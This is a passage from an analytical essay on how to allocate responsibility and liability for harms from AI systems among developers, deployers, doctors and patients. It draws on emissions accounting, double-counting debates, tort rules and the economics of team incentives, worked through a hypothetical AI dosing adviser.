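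Even these figures overstate how well the companies disclose AI risks, because a very general warning was enough to count. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample rested on sentences like Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that harms to other people tend to appear in the filings once somebody can make the company pay for them. Anyone who used the filings to divide responsibility would therefore be relying on a record of risks to investors that omits many injuries.

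Asking the companies directly does not help much. Richards and colleagues found that when journalists or regulators got a statement, the company often blamed a third party or the user. In one case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) identifies this as a common strategy, in which companies say they only provide tools and that whoever makes the decisions is responsible. Other companies blame the AI system itself.

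### Lessons that carry over

Some lessons from emissions accounting apply even to harm that isn't measured in tonnes. One is that an account should state its boundary, because moving the boundary changes the shares even when everyone behaves the same way. The 25–75 split stopped at the sale of the adviser. Suppose the account also includes the doctor, who charges the patient $100 and adds $60 of value. The shares become 10% for the developer, 30% for the software firm and 60% for the doctor. If the account instead leaves out the doctor but includes a cloud company that the developer pays $4 per consultation, the developer's share is 15% and the cloud company's is 10%.

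The shares should also stay the same however a company arranges its subsidiaries. Shares based on value added meet this condition only if related companies charge each other market prices. The developer could sell its own reseller access for $1 and have the reseller charge the software firm $10. The reseller would then owe 22.5% of the loss and the developer only 2.5%. A court could prevent this by treating companies with a common owner as one.

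Another safeguard is to base liability on control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, and would allocate liability for a failure in a layer to whoever controls that layer. Recording a downstream company as the owner of the deployed system would not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This approach also handles the free model better, because the developer controlled the training whatever it charged. But it does not settle how to divide liability when failures in several layers together cause one injury.

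Whoever draws up an account of responsibility should also decide what it is for. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it and making reparation for it. In the dosing case, the doctor could halt the harm by ceasing to use the adviser, but only the software firm or the developer could correct the error, and an insurer might be best able to pay reparation. A single set of percentages would not serve all three purposes.

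Lenzen and colleagues hoped that sharing responsibility would encourage companies to discuss improvements with their suppliers and customers. They also cited critics of shared responsibility for consumer waste, who found that it left no single party clearly in charge and so weakened the drive to prevent waste. The same could happen if a regulator gave the developer 25% of a duty to test for dosing errors. Payments carry less of this risk, because a developer that owes $25,000 knows exactly how much it has to pay.

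### The personal footprint argument

Counting by demand also faces a political objection. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, compare blaming individual AI users with blaming individuals for climate change. Critics attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles, although individual lifestyle choices have a limited effect on the climate. Maitra and colleagues see the same pattern when people calculate the energy cost of thanking a chatbot, or when OpenAI adds a small notice to ChatGPT telling users to check important information. They think it is unfair to rely on users' self-restraint when companies design chatbots to sound confident and suggest further questions.

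Maitra and colleagues also argue that blaming users is counterproductive. Policy debates can cover only so many issues, and they cite research on climate debates in which talk of individual responsibility tended to crowd out talk of systemic causes. If AI debates work the same way, assigning the whole loss to the doctor could also distract lawmakers from the developer. They do not excuse all users, however, and accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI tools.

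The best reply is that individual conduct matters far more in a case like the doctor's. A doctor who checks a dose may single-handedly prevent an injury, whereas a user who sends fewer prompts makes almost no difference to the climate. The comparison with personal carbon footprints therefore suits AI's energy use better than medical errors.

Excusing users can also help everyone avoid acting. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) applies Pierre Peyretou's idea of an "inaction triangle" to AI. Citizens blame AI companies for lacking climate ambition, the companies reply that they only respond to what customers and other stakeholders need, and each has a good reason to do nothing.

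The claim about crowding out is harder to answer. A doctor's duty to check doses does not cancel the developer's duty to test its model, but the public may still lose interest in the developer once it has blamed the doctor. The danger is probably smaller in a lawsuit than in a policy debate, because a patient's lawyer has a financial reason to look for other defendants who can pay.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most participants gave companies and governments some responsibility for dealing with potential harms, but many also thought users should verify AI output and avoid relying on it too much. The paper warns against "assigning responsibility without power" and calls for features that help users check facts. The software firm could, for instance, show the usual range of doses beside each recommendation, so that a doctor with ten minutes for each patient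 has time to compare them.

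## When counting the same harm twice is a mistake

If the developer, the software firm and the doctor each report the patient's overdose to a regulator, all three reports may be accurate, and each may help prevent another overdose. But a regulator that adds them up will count three overdoses when there was only one. Environmental accountants have argued for decades about when such overlaps matter.

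### Where the extra hectares come from

If each of the five parties in the glass-jar chain reported all upstream damage as well as its own, their reports would add up to 42.6 hectares instead of 8.8. The mine's 8 hectares would appear in all five reports and account for 40 of the 42.6. The glass maker's 0.4 would appear in four reports, the container firm's 0.2 in three and the food manufacturer's 0.2 in two. The overcount therefore grows as the chain gets longer, even if the damage stays the same. An idle agent between the food manufacturer and the consumer would file a sixth report of 8.8 hectares and raise the total to 51.4.

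Lenzen and colleagues found that no method fully meets all three goals for footprint standards. The table shows which goals each method misses.

| Method | Producers report | No double-counting | Full life cycle | Sum of reports (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports everything upstream | yes | no | yes | 42.6 |
| Full producer responsibility | yes | yes | no | 8.8 |
| Full consumer responsibility | no | yes | yes | 8.8 |
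| Shared responsibility | yes | yes | partly | 8.8 |

If every report has to cover the full life cycle, everyone downstream of a sand mine must include the harm from mining, and any two of their reports together count it twice. Better data would not prevent this double counting, but shared responsibility does, by letting each party report only a fraction of the harm from each stage.

A regulator of medical AI would face the same choice. It cannot require every company to report every injury it contributed to and also expect the reports to add up to the number of injured patients. It could tell the developer, the software firm and the doctor to each report a third of an overdose. The total would then be right, but the developer would learn less about its model from a report of "one third of an overdose" than from a report of "one overdose".

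### Overlap by design

Scope 3 covers the emissions upstream and downstream of a company, and it is designed so that many companies may report the same emissions. According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting*, two companies should not both report the same emissions as Scope 1, or both report them as Scope 2, although some do because they draw their boundaries differently.

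*What's Scope 3 Good For?* (Condon, 2023) gives the example of an oil well whose emissions count towards the Scope 3 totals of the insurer that underwrites it, the bank that lent money for it and the maker of the car that burns the oil. An investor with shares in the insurer, the bank and the oil company would count the same emissions several times. Condon notes that some people consider this "a feature, not a bug", because it reveals everyone with a stake in the well. Oil wells have far fewer insurers than customers, so campaigners might achieve more by pressuring the insurers.

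The overlap becomes an error when people compare the totals. Advocates of Scope 3 often say it makes up 75% of the emissions companies report. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute objects that this compares emissions that many companies count with emissions that only one company counts. The totals also cover different periods. In the year a manufacturer sells a product, its Scope 3 total includes all the emissions it expects from the product's lifetime of use, while its Scope 1 total includes only what the manufacturer released that year.

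Both problems would arise with AI. Suppose five software firms build dosage advisers on the same model, and each adviser gives 40 patients a year a wrong dose. Each firm reports 40 wrong doses and the developer reports 200, so the reports add up to 400 although only 200 patients got a wrong dose. The developer's figure is the best one for deciding whether to repair the model, but it doesn't mean the developer is five times as careless as each firm. If the developer instead reported all the wrong doses it expected over the model's lifetime, its figure would not be comparable with the firms' annual ones.

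Some double-counting has no such use. Condon describes a company that buys laptops and gets an emissions figure from the supplier that already includes the electricity the laptops will use. If the company then adds the emissions from its own electricity use, it counts the laptops' electricity twice in one report. The software firm would make the same mistake if it added complaints from doctors to complaints from patients without checking which ones concerned the same overdose.

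### Blame and accountability

The GHG Management Institute traces the dispute over Scope 3 to two ideas of responsibility. One is blame. Suppose ten people throw rocks at a window and break it, and ten others knowingly gathered the rocks for them. All twenty are to blame because all of them contributed. The other idea is accountability for a task. A project manager gives each task to one employee, who has to answer for it even if colleagues help. This would achieve little if everyone had to answer for every task.

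The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* argues that Scope 3 applies the idea of blame where companies need accountability. A company can influence a nearly infinite range of emissions, so influence doesn't naturally limit which ones belong in its account. The institute also rejects dividing each tonne by percentages of causation as impractical and highly subjective. It would instead assign emissions by convention, according to physical flows of matter or energy between a company and a source, and make the totals add up within an industry. Separate studies would estimate how much a particular action reduces emissions.

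The distinction is useful, but the physical rule would work badly for AI harm because the doctor who prescribed the overdose is physically closest to the patient, while a developer that hid its test results has almost no physical connection. The window example also leaves out the owner, who needs only one new pane even if twenty people are to blame for breaking the old one.

Barry and Cullity defend an overlapping method for counting countries' emissions. Governments now commonly pledge to reach "net zero", the point at which a country removes at least as much carbon from the air as it emits, and they count only emissions from their own territory. In an earlier paper, *Which emissions are mine?*, Barry argued that every accounting method proposed so far was inadequate, including consumption-based accounting. In *Which emissions belong to us?* (2025), Barry and Cullity argue that a national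 pledge should contribute to global climate action as a part contributes to a whole. They propose "contributory value-chain accounting", adjusted for trade between countries that are both on course for net zero. They defend it against objections that it double-counts, is infeasible, needs too much information and would create the wrong incentives.

Double counting is easier to accept for emissions than for credits. If an exporter and an importer both promise to eliminate the same tonne, emissions fall as long as either succeeds, and nobody needs to add the two promises together. But if both countries claim the carbon that one new forest absorbs, both can report net zero while their combined net emissions remain above zero.

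Credit for safety can also be counted twice. In the earlier example, the model gets 100 doses a year wrong and the software firm's filter stops 50 of them. The doctors check one dose in five, so without the filter they would have caught 20. If the firm claims 50 prevented errors and the doctors claim 20, the claims add up to 70, but together they prevent only 60. The other 10 are errors that the filter stopped and the doctors would also have caught. In reply to a reader's question about building with wood instead of steel, the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute recommends that the parties involved agree on who may claim the avoided emissions.

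### One figure for several purposes

Condon is less worried about double-counting than about people using a Scope 3 total for every purpose. The right boundary depends on whether they want to know what a company controls, what risks it faces or what harm it is responsible for. In 2021 Microsoft's emissions rose sharply, partly because people were using their Xbox consoles more during the pandemic. An investor assessing how climate regulation might affect Microsoft could reasonably ignore the electricity used by consoles already sold. But the increase mattered to Microsoft's engineers, and it prompted updates that made the consoles use less energy.

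In a summary of the article, Condon adds that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol designed its system to track one company's progress over time and warned against comparing companies, yet comparison seems to have become one of its main uses. She still thinks investors need Scope 3 data. If companies had to report only Scopes 1 and 2, a company could make its figures look better by paying another firm to run its dirtiest process.

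A count of AI injuries can be misleading in the same way. If the adviser's annual recommendations rose from 10,000 to 20,000 and the share that led to a patient receiving a wrong dose fell from 0.4% to 0.3%, the number of wrong doses would rise from 40 to 60. The adviser would be safer, but more patients would need compensation. A regulator judging the adviser's safety should look at the rate, and an insurer setting aside money for claims should look at the total.

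### Injuries, duties and blame

To count injuries accurately, the regulator can record each injury once and attach every party's report to that record. It would then know that one patient had an overdose and that three parties contributed to it. It could still list the injury under the developer, the firm and the doctor, as long as nobody added the three lists together.

Giving two parties a duty to prevent the same injury is not double counting, so it needs no precaution against it, although two safeguards cost more than one. The GHG Management Institute's rule of one owner per task is sensible for tasks such as testing the model on this drug, but it would be dangerous for the goal of preventing overdoses. If the law made only the doctors responsible for that goal, the software firm might remove its filter. The doctors, still checking one dose in five, would catch 20 of the 100 errors, and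 80 patients would get a wrong dose instead of 40.

As Zimmerman's argument implies, blame can also add up to more than 100%. *Who Is Responsible* considers two assassins who agree to shoot a victim at the same moment, where either shot alone would have killed. If each could escape blame because the victim would have died anyway, anyone planning a crime could avoid blame by recruiting one more person than the crime needed. Likewise, an inquiry could rate the developer 90% blameworthy for hiding its tests and the doctor 40% for failing to check the dose, and the 130% total would not be a mistake.

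A court could not use those figures directly as shares of the payment, because the patient would receive $130,000 for a loss of $100,000. Without implying that either party behaved less badly, it could scale them down so that the developer pays about $69,000 and the doctor about $31,000.

A regulator might deliberately charge firms for more than the total harm to give each a stronger reason to take care. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* raises this possibility for emissions that several firms produce jointly. But the extra charge is then an incentive and should not go to the victim as compensation.

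### The rule against double recovery

American courts use the "one satisfaction" rule to prevent victims from recovering twice for the same loss. In 2000, the Indiana Supreme Court described the state's traditional principle that an injured party "is entitled to only one satisfaction for a single injury". Suppose the software firm settles with the patient for $40,000 and a court later finds the doctor liable for the whole $100,000. If the doctor paid in full, the patient would receive $140,000. Under the rule, the court deducts the settlement and the doctor pays $60,000.

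Under joint and several liability, the developer and the doctor may each be liable for the full $100,000, but the rule allows the patient to collect that amount only once.

The one-satisfaction rule also does not require a method for dividing the loss. Loeb & Loeb's *BUC Int'l Corp. v. Int'l Yacht Council Ltd. et al* (2008) describes a copyright case in which the trial court refused to deduct earlier settlements from a judgment, reasoning that copyright law gives defendants no right of contribution, which is a right to recover part of what they pay from other wrongdoers. The appeals court reversed because whether the victim receives too much is a separate matter from how wrongdoers share the cost among themselves.

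It can be difficult to tell whether two payments are for the same loss. Under the approach in the Texas Supreme Court's *Bay, Ltd. v. The Most Reverend Wm. Michael Mulvey*, a defendant who proves there was a settlement gets credit for all of it, unless the plaintiff proves that some or all of it was for a different injury. If $10,000 of the software firm's $40,000 was for leaking the patient's medical records, and the patient can prove this, the doctor owes $70,000. If the settlement agreement is too vague to prove it, the doctor owes only $60,000, and the patient in effect loses the $10,000 for the leak.

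Fines and punitive damages serve purposes other than compensation. A fine normally goes to the state. Punitive damages go to the victim, but courts award them to punish and deter. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $200,000 in punitive damages for hiding its tests, and a regulator fines it $50,000. With the $100,000 in compensation, the total bill is $350,000, but nobody has counted the loss twice.

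A US appeals court considered a similar question in a case published on FindLaw. A company called Uthe won about $9 million in a Singapore arbitration for its actual losses from a conspiracy and was paid in full. It then pursued a US claim under a racketeering law that allows victims to recover triple damages. The trial court held that the one-satisfaction rule barred the claim, but the appeals court reversed and sent the case back.

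Full compensation therefore does not necessarily rule out a further award, but the court still has to separate the compensation from the rest. If a similar law covered the overdose, triple damages would be $300,000. A patient who had already received $100,000 should get another $200,000, because another $300,000 would include the original loss again. Correcting the arithmetic would not answer objections to the penalty itself, such as that the extra money is an undeserved windfall for the patient or that the punishment is too harsh.

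### Harms assigned to no one

An account can also leave a harm out. For *Responsibility for carbon emissions in supply chains* (2026), Halat, Childe and colleagues surveyed and interviewed sustainability experts about double-counting and under-reporting. Their proposals include standard boundaries, a single allocation scheme and government intervention. The two errors need attention together, because the easiest way to eliminate an overlap is to narrow everyone's boundaries, which may leave some harms outside all of them.

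Harms can disappear from public disclosures when assets change hands. Condon describes how oil companies sell fields to private buyers, who are not covered by most disclosure rules, so the emissions drop out of the public accounts even though the wells may still be producing. In the dosing case, the developer might have to disclose its risks to investors, while the software firm, as a private company, does not. If the developer considers overdoses the software firm's problem, investors will find no mention of them.

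A strict definition of causation can also leave nobody responsible for a harm. The GHG Management Institute observes that if companies had to report only the indirect emissions they alone caused, they would report none, because every emission has many causes. Likewise, if each party owed payment only for injuries it alone caused, nobody would owe anything for an overdose that required three lapses.

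Companies can also disclaim responsibility. The developer's licence might forbid medical use, the software firm's terms might instruct doctors to verify every dose, and the doctor's consent form might warn that AI makes mistakes. Each document shifts responsibility to somebody else, and if a court enforced them all against the patient, the patient would bear the whole $100,000. Courts have good reason to treat these documents differently. The licence can settle which of the two companies bears a loss, but the patient never agreed to it. An indemnity, in which one company promises to cover the other's liability, at least identifies who will pay.

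Ignorance that excuses one party may still count against another. Düvel and García-Portela argue that if people are ignorant about climate change because their government removed the subject from schools, their emissions should still count towards their country's total, because the government is responsible for their ignorance. By the same reasoning, if the software firm deleted the developer's warning about this drug, the doctor's ignorance may excuse the doctor but should count against the firm.

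Even when the whole loss has been allocated, the patient can be left without full compensation. If the software firm is bankrupt and the developer owes only its $25,000 under the value-added split, the patient bears the other $75,000. An account of who finally bears the loss should therefore include the patient. Otherwise it would show the loss as fully allocated and omit the $75,000 that was never paid.

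Some harms will be nobody's fault even after courts have rejected bad excuses. For emissions that are nobody's fault, Düvel and García-Portela use another principle, such as ability to pay. For AI, a compensation fund could cover such harms. Suppose one in a hundred of the adviser's 40 wrong doses a year causes a $100,000 loss. The average cost is $40,000 a year, so a levy of $4 on each of the 10,000 recommendations would cover it, apart from the fund's running costs. The fund could pay the patient even if every party had a good excuse or no money, but a flat levy would charge a careful software firm as much as a careless one.

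## How the division of a loss changes the care that parties take

Economists judge liability rules largely by whether they give each party a reason to take precautions worth their cost. A flat levy of $4 per recommendation on a software firm would compensate an injured patient, but the firm would save nothing by preventing errors. Shares that add up exactly to the loss also often perform badly by this standard.

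### Four rules for the same loss

In a hypothetical case that leaves the doctor aside for now, the adviser has a 12% chance of causing a $100,000 injury in a given year. The developer could test its model on more drugs, and the software firm could install a filter. Each precaution costs $3,000 and lowers the chance of injury by four percentage points, whatever the other company does. Each therefore reduces the expected loss by $4,000, so both companies should act. Together, the precautions cut the expected loss from $12,000 a year to $4,000, and the $6,000 spent on them brings the total cost to $10,000.

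Under a 50–50 split, a developer that runs the tests pays the full $3,000 but gets only half of the $4,000 saving, and the software firm gets the other half. The software firm faces the same choice about its filter, so neither company acts. A company will act only if its share of the loss is above 75%, since 75% of $4,000 is $3,000. An 80–20 split therefore gives one company enough reason to act, but no split can give both companies more than 75%.

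Now suppose that each company must pay the whole loss, one to the patient and the other to the state. Each saves $4,000 by spending $3,000, so both spend it. But each also expects to pay $4,000 for the injuries that still happen. Their combined costs are therefore $14,000, while the service costs society only $10,000. If the adviser is worth $12,000 a year to its users after its other running costs are deducted, the companies will close it even though it is worth keeping.

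Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays no damages. If the software firm has installed its filter and the developer skips the tests, the developer is the only negligent party. It saves $3,000 but expects to pay 8% of $100,000, or $8,000. Both companies therefore take care, and patients bear the remaining $4,000. Because the companies' own costs are only $6,000, they will run an adviser that is worth $8,000 to its users even though it costs society $10,000.

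| Rule | Who takes care | Chance of injury | Companies' costs | Left to patients | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 split | neither | 12% | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| 80–20 split | the company with 80% | 8% | $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 |
| Each pays the whole loss | both | 4% | $14,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Negligence | both | 4% | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

Lawmakers often prefer strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful, because it gives people a reason to do them less often. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) gives the example of driving. Drivers who must pay for accidents have a reason to drive less as well as more carefully.

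Negligence requires a court to know how much care was worthwhile. If judges think that testing an AI dosing tool on more drugs is unnecessary, the developer will not run those tests. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it gives victims no reason to protect themselves. That matters more for pedestrians near self-driving cars than for a patient who cannot judge a dose.

### Why shares that add up give too little care

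The failure of the 50–50 split is an example of a general result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied groups whose members produce something together while each decides privately how hard to work. He concluded that such a team needs an outsider to run an incentive scheme in which the members' rewards or penalties do not add up to what the team produced.

Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* set out a proof. It starts with a team in which everyone is working exactly as hard as they should, and any member could slack off just enough to lower the team's output by $1.

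1. To keep a member from slacking, the scheme must cut that member's pay by at least as much as slacking would save in effort.
2. The scheme cannot tell who slacked, so it has to threaten all the members with these cuts at once.
3. If pay always adds up to output, the cuts add up to exactly $1, so the members' possible savings cannot add up to more than $1.
4. When effort is at the right level, the last bit of it costs about as much as it produces, so each member could save about $1. With two members, the savings add up to about $2, which contradicts the third step.

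The proof applies when people can vary their effort by small amounts, because there is then always a last precaution that is barely worth taking. With all-or-nothing precautions, a split sometimes works. If the tests and the filter cost $1,500 each, both companies would act under a 50–50 split, since each would save $2,000. The problem gets worse as the supply chain gets longer. Among five companies with equal shares, each would keep only $800 of the $4,000 its precaution saves.

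Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work for people who dislike risk. Some balanced schemes can work for them, and the one that works most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result. A court seems unlikely to excuse one company at the others' expense just to make them all more careful.

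### Charging for more than the harm

Research on supply chain emissions reached a similar conclusion. *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2011) models a supply chain as a set of processes, each of which any combination of firms may influence. It finds that a regulator has to allocate more emissions than the chain releases to get the best effort from every firm. It calls the usual concern with avoiding double-counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives. The version published in 2013, *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting*, shows that double-counting is needed even if the carbon tax equals the true cost of the damage. It is also needed if there is no regulator and a leading firm offsets all the chain's emissions, then recovers some of the cost from the other firms by contract.

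ISA (2024), a sustainability research group at the University of Sydney, instead recommends the 50–50 split for footprint accounts because it "removes double-counting". The two recommendations are compatible as long as nobody uses the same figures for both purposes. A tax based on a 50–50 account would give each firm only half the incentive it should have to reduce an emission that both can influence.

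How much a regulator must overcharge depends on what it knows. In the care example, it could charge each company slightly more than 75% of the loss, or just over 150% in total, but only if it knew that the precautions cost $3,000. Charging each company 100% works whatever the precautions cost, because each company then gains the full benefit of its own care.

The regulator could also return the excess so that worthwhile services stay open. Suppose each company must pay the whole loss after an injury but receives a fixed $2,000 a year. The companies' combined costs fall from $14,000 to $10,000, and the refunds cost the state $4,000, the same amount it expects to collect. The companies have the same incentive to take care as before because the refund doesn't depend on whether anyone is injured.

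But a company might launch a useless service just to collect the refund. The two companies would also have a strong reason to hide injuries. They could secretly pay the patient $150,000 to avoid a $200,000 bill, and the patient would be better off too.

Some regulators may not be able to charge firms for more than the total loss, either because the law forbids it or because companies would resist. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* recommends the Shapley value for regulators of emissions who face this limit. The paper assumes that each firm knows what it would cost to pollute less but the regulator does not. Of all the schemes whose charges add up to total emissions, the Shapley value keeps pollution closest to the best level in the worst case.

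The care example shows why equal shares can be a cautious choice. The adviser needs both companies, so the Shapley value splits the loss 50–50. An 80–20 split did better when both precautions cost $3,000. But if the company with the 20% share could take its precaution for $1,500, it still would not act, because it would save only $800. Under a 50–50 split, it would save $2,000 and act. A regulator that doesn't know the costs therefore takes a bigger risk with unequal shares. Still, being the best additive scheme is a modest achievement, since under equal shares neither company acts when precautions cost $3,000.

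### The least-cost avoider

Another approach is to put the whole loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, whom economists call the least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea influential in 1970. In the earlier example, the software firm would bear the whole loss because its $2,000 filter costs less than the $500,000 correction to the model.

The approach works best when one precaution makes the other unnecessary. Suppose the tests cost $3,000 and the filter costs $2,500. Either would lower the chance of injury from 12% to 8%, and using both would lower it no further. Under a 50–50 split, neither company acts. If the software firm is liable for everything, it installs the filter. If the developer is liable for everything, it can pay the software firm $2,800 to install the filter, which is cheaper than running the tests. As Buiten and colleagues point out,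 the law can therefore make one type of company liable in advance without knowing which has the lower costs, provided the companies can bargain.

Now suppose that the precautions work only together, lowering the chance from 12% to 4%. Under a 50–50 split, each company would save $4,000 by spending $3,000, but only if the other also acted. If either company doubts that the other will act, it will not spend the money, and then neither acts. Buiten and colleagues suggest letting companies prove in court that they took care and holding any company that cannot do so fully liable. Where care is a matter of degree and courts cannot verify it, a 50–50 split leads to too little care even if the companies trust each other.

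Buiten and colleagues also show that a court may not need to collect more than the loss. In their example, a lapse by either of two companies raises the chance of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%. Two of the five percentage points are due to carelessness, so the court charges each company two-fifths of the loss, or €400,000. The court collects only €800,000 in total, but a careless company still expects to pay 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, which equals the expected harm its lapse adds.

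This is difficult because the court has to know both probabilities and whether the companies ran the higher risk. If it charged each company €400,000 after every accident, a careful company would still expect to pay €12,000, and carelessness would add only €8,000 to that.

Making only one party liable is a mistake when several should take precautions. In the earlier example, a developer that bears the whole loss will run the tests, but the software firm has no reason to install a filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that a party that can reduce harm but bears none of the loss will invest too little in safety. It criticises current law for exposing the person who approves the last step of an AI system's work to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

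In the dosing case, that person is the doctor, who is probably not the cheapest avoider of a software error. In the example with 10,000 recommendations a year, the doctors checked one dose in five and missed 40 errors. Catching those would take another 8,000 checks, or 200 per error. A doctor who spends longer on one patient's dose also keeps other patients waiting. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models an online clinic with this kind of limited capacity, in which liability affects how staff behave.

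Liability for doctors can also affect how companies design their AI tools. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) considers an American rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, that can make a doctor liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. In the paper's model, raising liability from a low level can turn overuse of the tool into underuse, and raising it further can bring back overuse. Overuse presumably returns because the AI company improves the tool and doctors then trust it more. At some levels of liability, the rule leaves the patients it was meant to protect with less access to AI. The paper recommends combining standards for algorithms with measures that govern their use, such as audits and changes to what insurers reimburse.

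### Rules that target one company

A safety standard for only one company can reduce the other's care. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that chooses an initial level of safety, β₀, and a specialist firm that adapts the model and may raise the level to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, and the developer receives a fraction δ of it. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

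developer's payoff = δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of making the product safer. The table illustrates the model when the software firm is the specialist and revenue is split equally (δ = 1/2).

| Minimum safety required | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Software firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
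| 0.49 from the software firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1 from the software firm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no regulation, the developer and the software firm reach a safety level of 0.50. If the law requires 0.49 from the software firm, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the firm will meet the standard alone as long as it makes a small profit. The final product is then slightly less safe than with no law, and the software firm loses almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard for the specialist (here, the software firm) has this effect however the companies share revenue, unless one of them takes it all. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

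Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and increase both companies' earnings. A promise between the companies would not achieve this, because the software firm would break it. Once the developer had reached 0.50, the software firm would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.250 by continuing to 1. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a "commitment device" that removes this temptation, and suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

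The model includes no injured patient and no damages. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when they cannot see how safe it is. The model gives a reason not to place a weak duty on deployers alone, but no one should use its figures to set an actual standard.

Shifting liability for accidents from the firms that use an AI model to its developer may not change how much any of them invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes this shift in an economic model where the developer charges by the token (a small unit of text). The developer raises its fees to cover the liability, and every company's profits and investment in safety stay the same. This result depends on how easily the developer can raise its fees. A developer with strong rivals might have to absorb some of the cost, and one that gives its model away has no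 fee to raise. Even if nothing else changes, an injured person may benefit from having a richer company to sue.

### Companies too poor to pay

A company has less reason to prevent a $100,000 loss if it cannot pay the full amount. Suppose the software firm is liable for the whole loss but has only $30,000 in assets. A $3,000 filter that lowers the chance of injury by four percentage points would save the firm an expected $1,200 (4% of $30,000), so the firm will not buy it. The filter would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $75,000 in assets.

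Negligence gives the software firm a stronger incentive to install the filter. If the developer is careful, installing it frees the firm from an 8% chance of having to pay, so assets of $37,500 are enough to make the filter worthwhile. A firm with $30,000 would not install it under either rule.

If a law made the developer responsible for whatever the software firm could not pay, the developer would have a reason to check a customer's finances and safety measures before granting a licence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes a related rule, joint and several liability, for cases where a deployer and a user were both negligent. The study's mock jurors gave little sign of inventing fault by a rich deployer to make sure that the victim gets paid, which is one worry about this rule.

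Compulsory insurance would also protect the patient, but Buiten and colleagues warn that it weakens the incentive to reduce harm. A software firm that pays the same premium with or without a filter saves nothing by installing one. If the insurer can inspect the filter and lower the premium by $4,000, the firm will install it regardless of its assets. The incentive to take care therefore depends largely on whether insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one.

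### How contracts repair or undo the division

Companies can partly correct a poor legal rule by contract. If a court would make the developer pay the whole loss, the developer can offer the software firm $3,500 to install the filter. The developer saves $4,000, the software firm makes a $500 profit, and both precautions are in place.

This requires that the developer can verify that the filter exists and works. Otherwise, the only incentive it can offer the software firm is a share of the loss. But the software firm would need a share above 75%, which leaves the developer with less than 25% and no reason to run its own tests. Buiten and colleagues make this point about precautions that work only in combination. Holmstrom's result implies that private contracts face the same obstacle as courts when nobody can observe care.

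Contracts can also undo a legal division. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to companies that build products on its models, show how one developer allocates risk:

- Anthropic promises to cover claims that a customer's authorised use of its services, or the output, violates a third party's intellectual property.
- The customer promises to cover claims related to the inputs that it or its users provide, or to their use of the services in breach of Anthropic's policies.
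- Apart from these indemnities, neither side owes the other more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, or anything for indirect losses.
- The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and when a human should review it.

Suppose that the developer in the dosing case uses these terms and that the software firm has paid it $10,000 in the past year. If the patient recovers $100,000 from the software firm, the firm can reclaim at most $10,000 from the developer, and the exclusion of indirect losses might prevent even that. The developer then stands to lose only $10,000, so its tests save it just $400.

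The patient has not signed the contract and can still sue the developer directly. The developer might then argue that the claim is "related to" an input, the doctor's question, and that the software firm must cover it. Anthropic's terms limit this by excluding claims to the extent that they arise from the protected party's own fraud, wilful misconduct or breach of law, so a developer that had hidden its test results might lose the protection. Some laws and bills would forbid certain clauses that shift liability downstream.

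Such terms seem to be common. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, which rates contracts. In its sample, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, while only 38% cap the customer's. But 81% of other online software vendors also cap their own liability, so AI vendors are not very unusual in this. They differ more in what they promise. Only 17% of the AI contracts guarantee that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42% for other online software, and only 17% commit the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36%.

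A cap on the developer's liability can be fair between two companies. A developer that charges $10 per consultation cannot insure every use of its model at that price, and the software firm may know its own doctors much better than the developer does. The cap makes care worse only if it removes the developer's reason to take precautions that nobody else can take, such as testing the model during training.

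### Insurers begin to exclude AI

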